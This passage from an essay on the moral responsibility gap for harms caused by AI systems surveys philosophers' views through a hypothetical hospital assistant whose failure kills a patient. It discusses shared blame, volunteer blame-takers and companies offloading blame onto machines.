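Oimann and Tollon examined seven authors on the subject. All those who believed in a responsibility gap also held that responsibility depends on facts about agents, not on how people respond to them. This makes sense, because it may turn out that no agent meets the conditions for responsibility, whereas people can adapt their responses to a new case. But they could adapt them badly, by blaming whoever is nearest because the victim's family wants someone to blame.

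Kiener (2025) argues that harms from AI involve an abundance of responsibility, because many agents are responsible at once. In the ward case, these could include the company that sold the assistant, the hospital that moved it from another ward without further tests, and perhaps a manager who ignored earlier complaints. None of them could have predicted this particular death, but that excuses them only if they had no good reason to expect trouble. A hospital that has tested an assistant on only one ward has good reason to think it might fail on another, even if nobody can say how. So the predictive objection makes the responsibility gap smaller, because the less reason people have to trust a machine in new situations, the harder it is to excuse those who put it there.

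Some gaps in responsibility would remain. If everyone had tested the assistant carefully and a very rare failure still killed a patient, the death might be nobody's fault, as some hospital deaths already are. The company can still be made to pay under strict product liability. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Danaher welcomes some of these gaps. When two patients need the last bed in intensive care, for example, leaving the choice to a machine might spare a doctor the burden of having made it. The hospital would still be responsible for deciding to let a machine choose.

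Champagne and Ryan Tonkens propose filling the gap with a volunteer who accepts responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous machine does. Behdadi and Munthe point out that the gap remains if nobody volunteers, and that if the machine itself deserved the blame, a volunteer could not take it away. The arrangement might still make people more careful about switching such machines on, but a hospital could also pay a junior employee to accept blame for decisions other people made.

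Blaming the machine may let its makers escape responsibility. Stuart and Kneer expect companies to want to offload responsibility onto their machines. Holding the assistant responsible would not logically excuse anyone else, because blame isn't a fixed quantity. But in practice, an inquiry has limited time and public anger fades. A company could announce that it had withdrawn the assistant that killed the patient, publish the assistant's apology, and install a slightly different version the following week.

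The story about Jarvis doesn't show how likely this is to work, because participants rated only Jarvis and not the farming company that employed him or the firm that built the robot. A better test would describe the same death to two groups, include the assistant's apology in only one version, and ask both groups how much the assistant's makers were to blame. Meanwhile, hospitals could extend the rule that Coeckelbergh proposed for machines that didn't look like moral agents to machines that do. Under that rule, the makers and users would have to show that they were not at fault, however sorry the assistant sounded.
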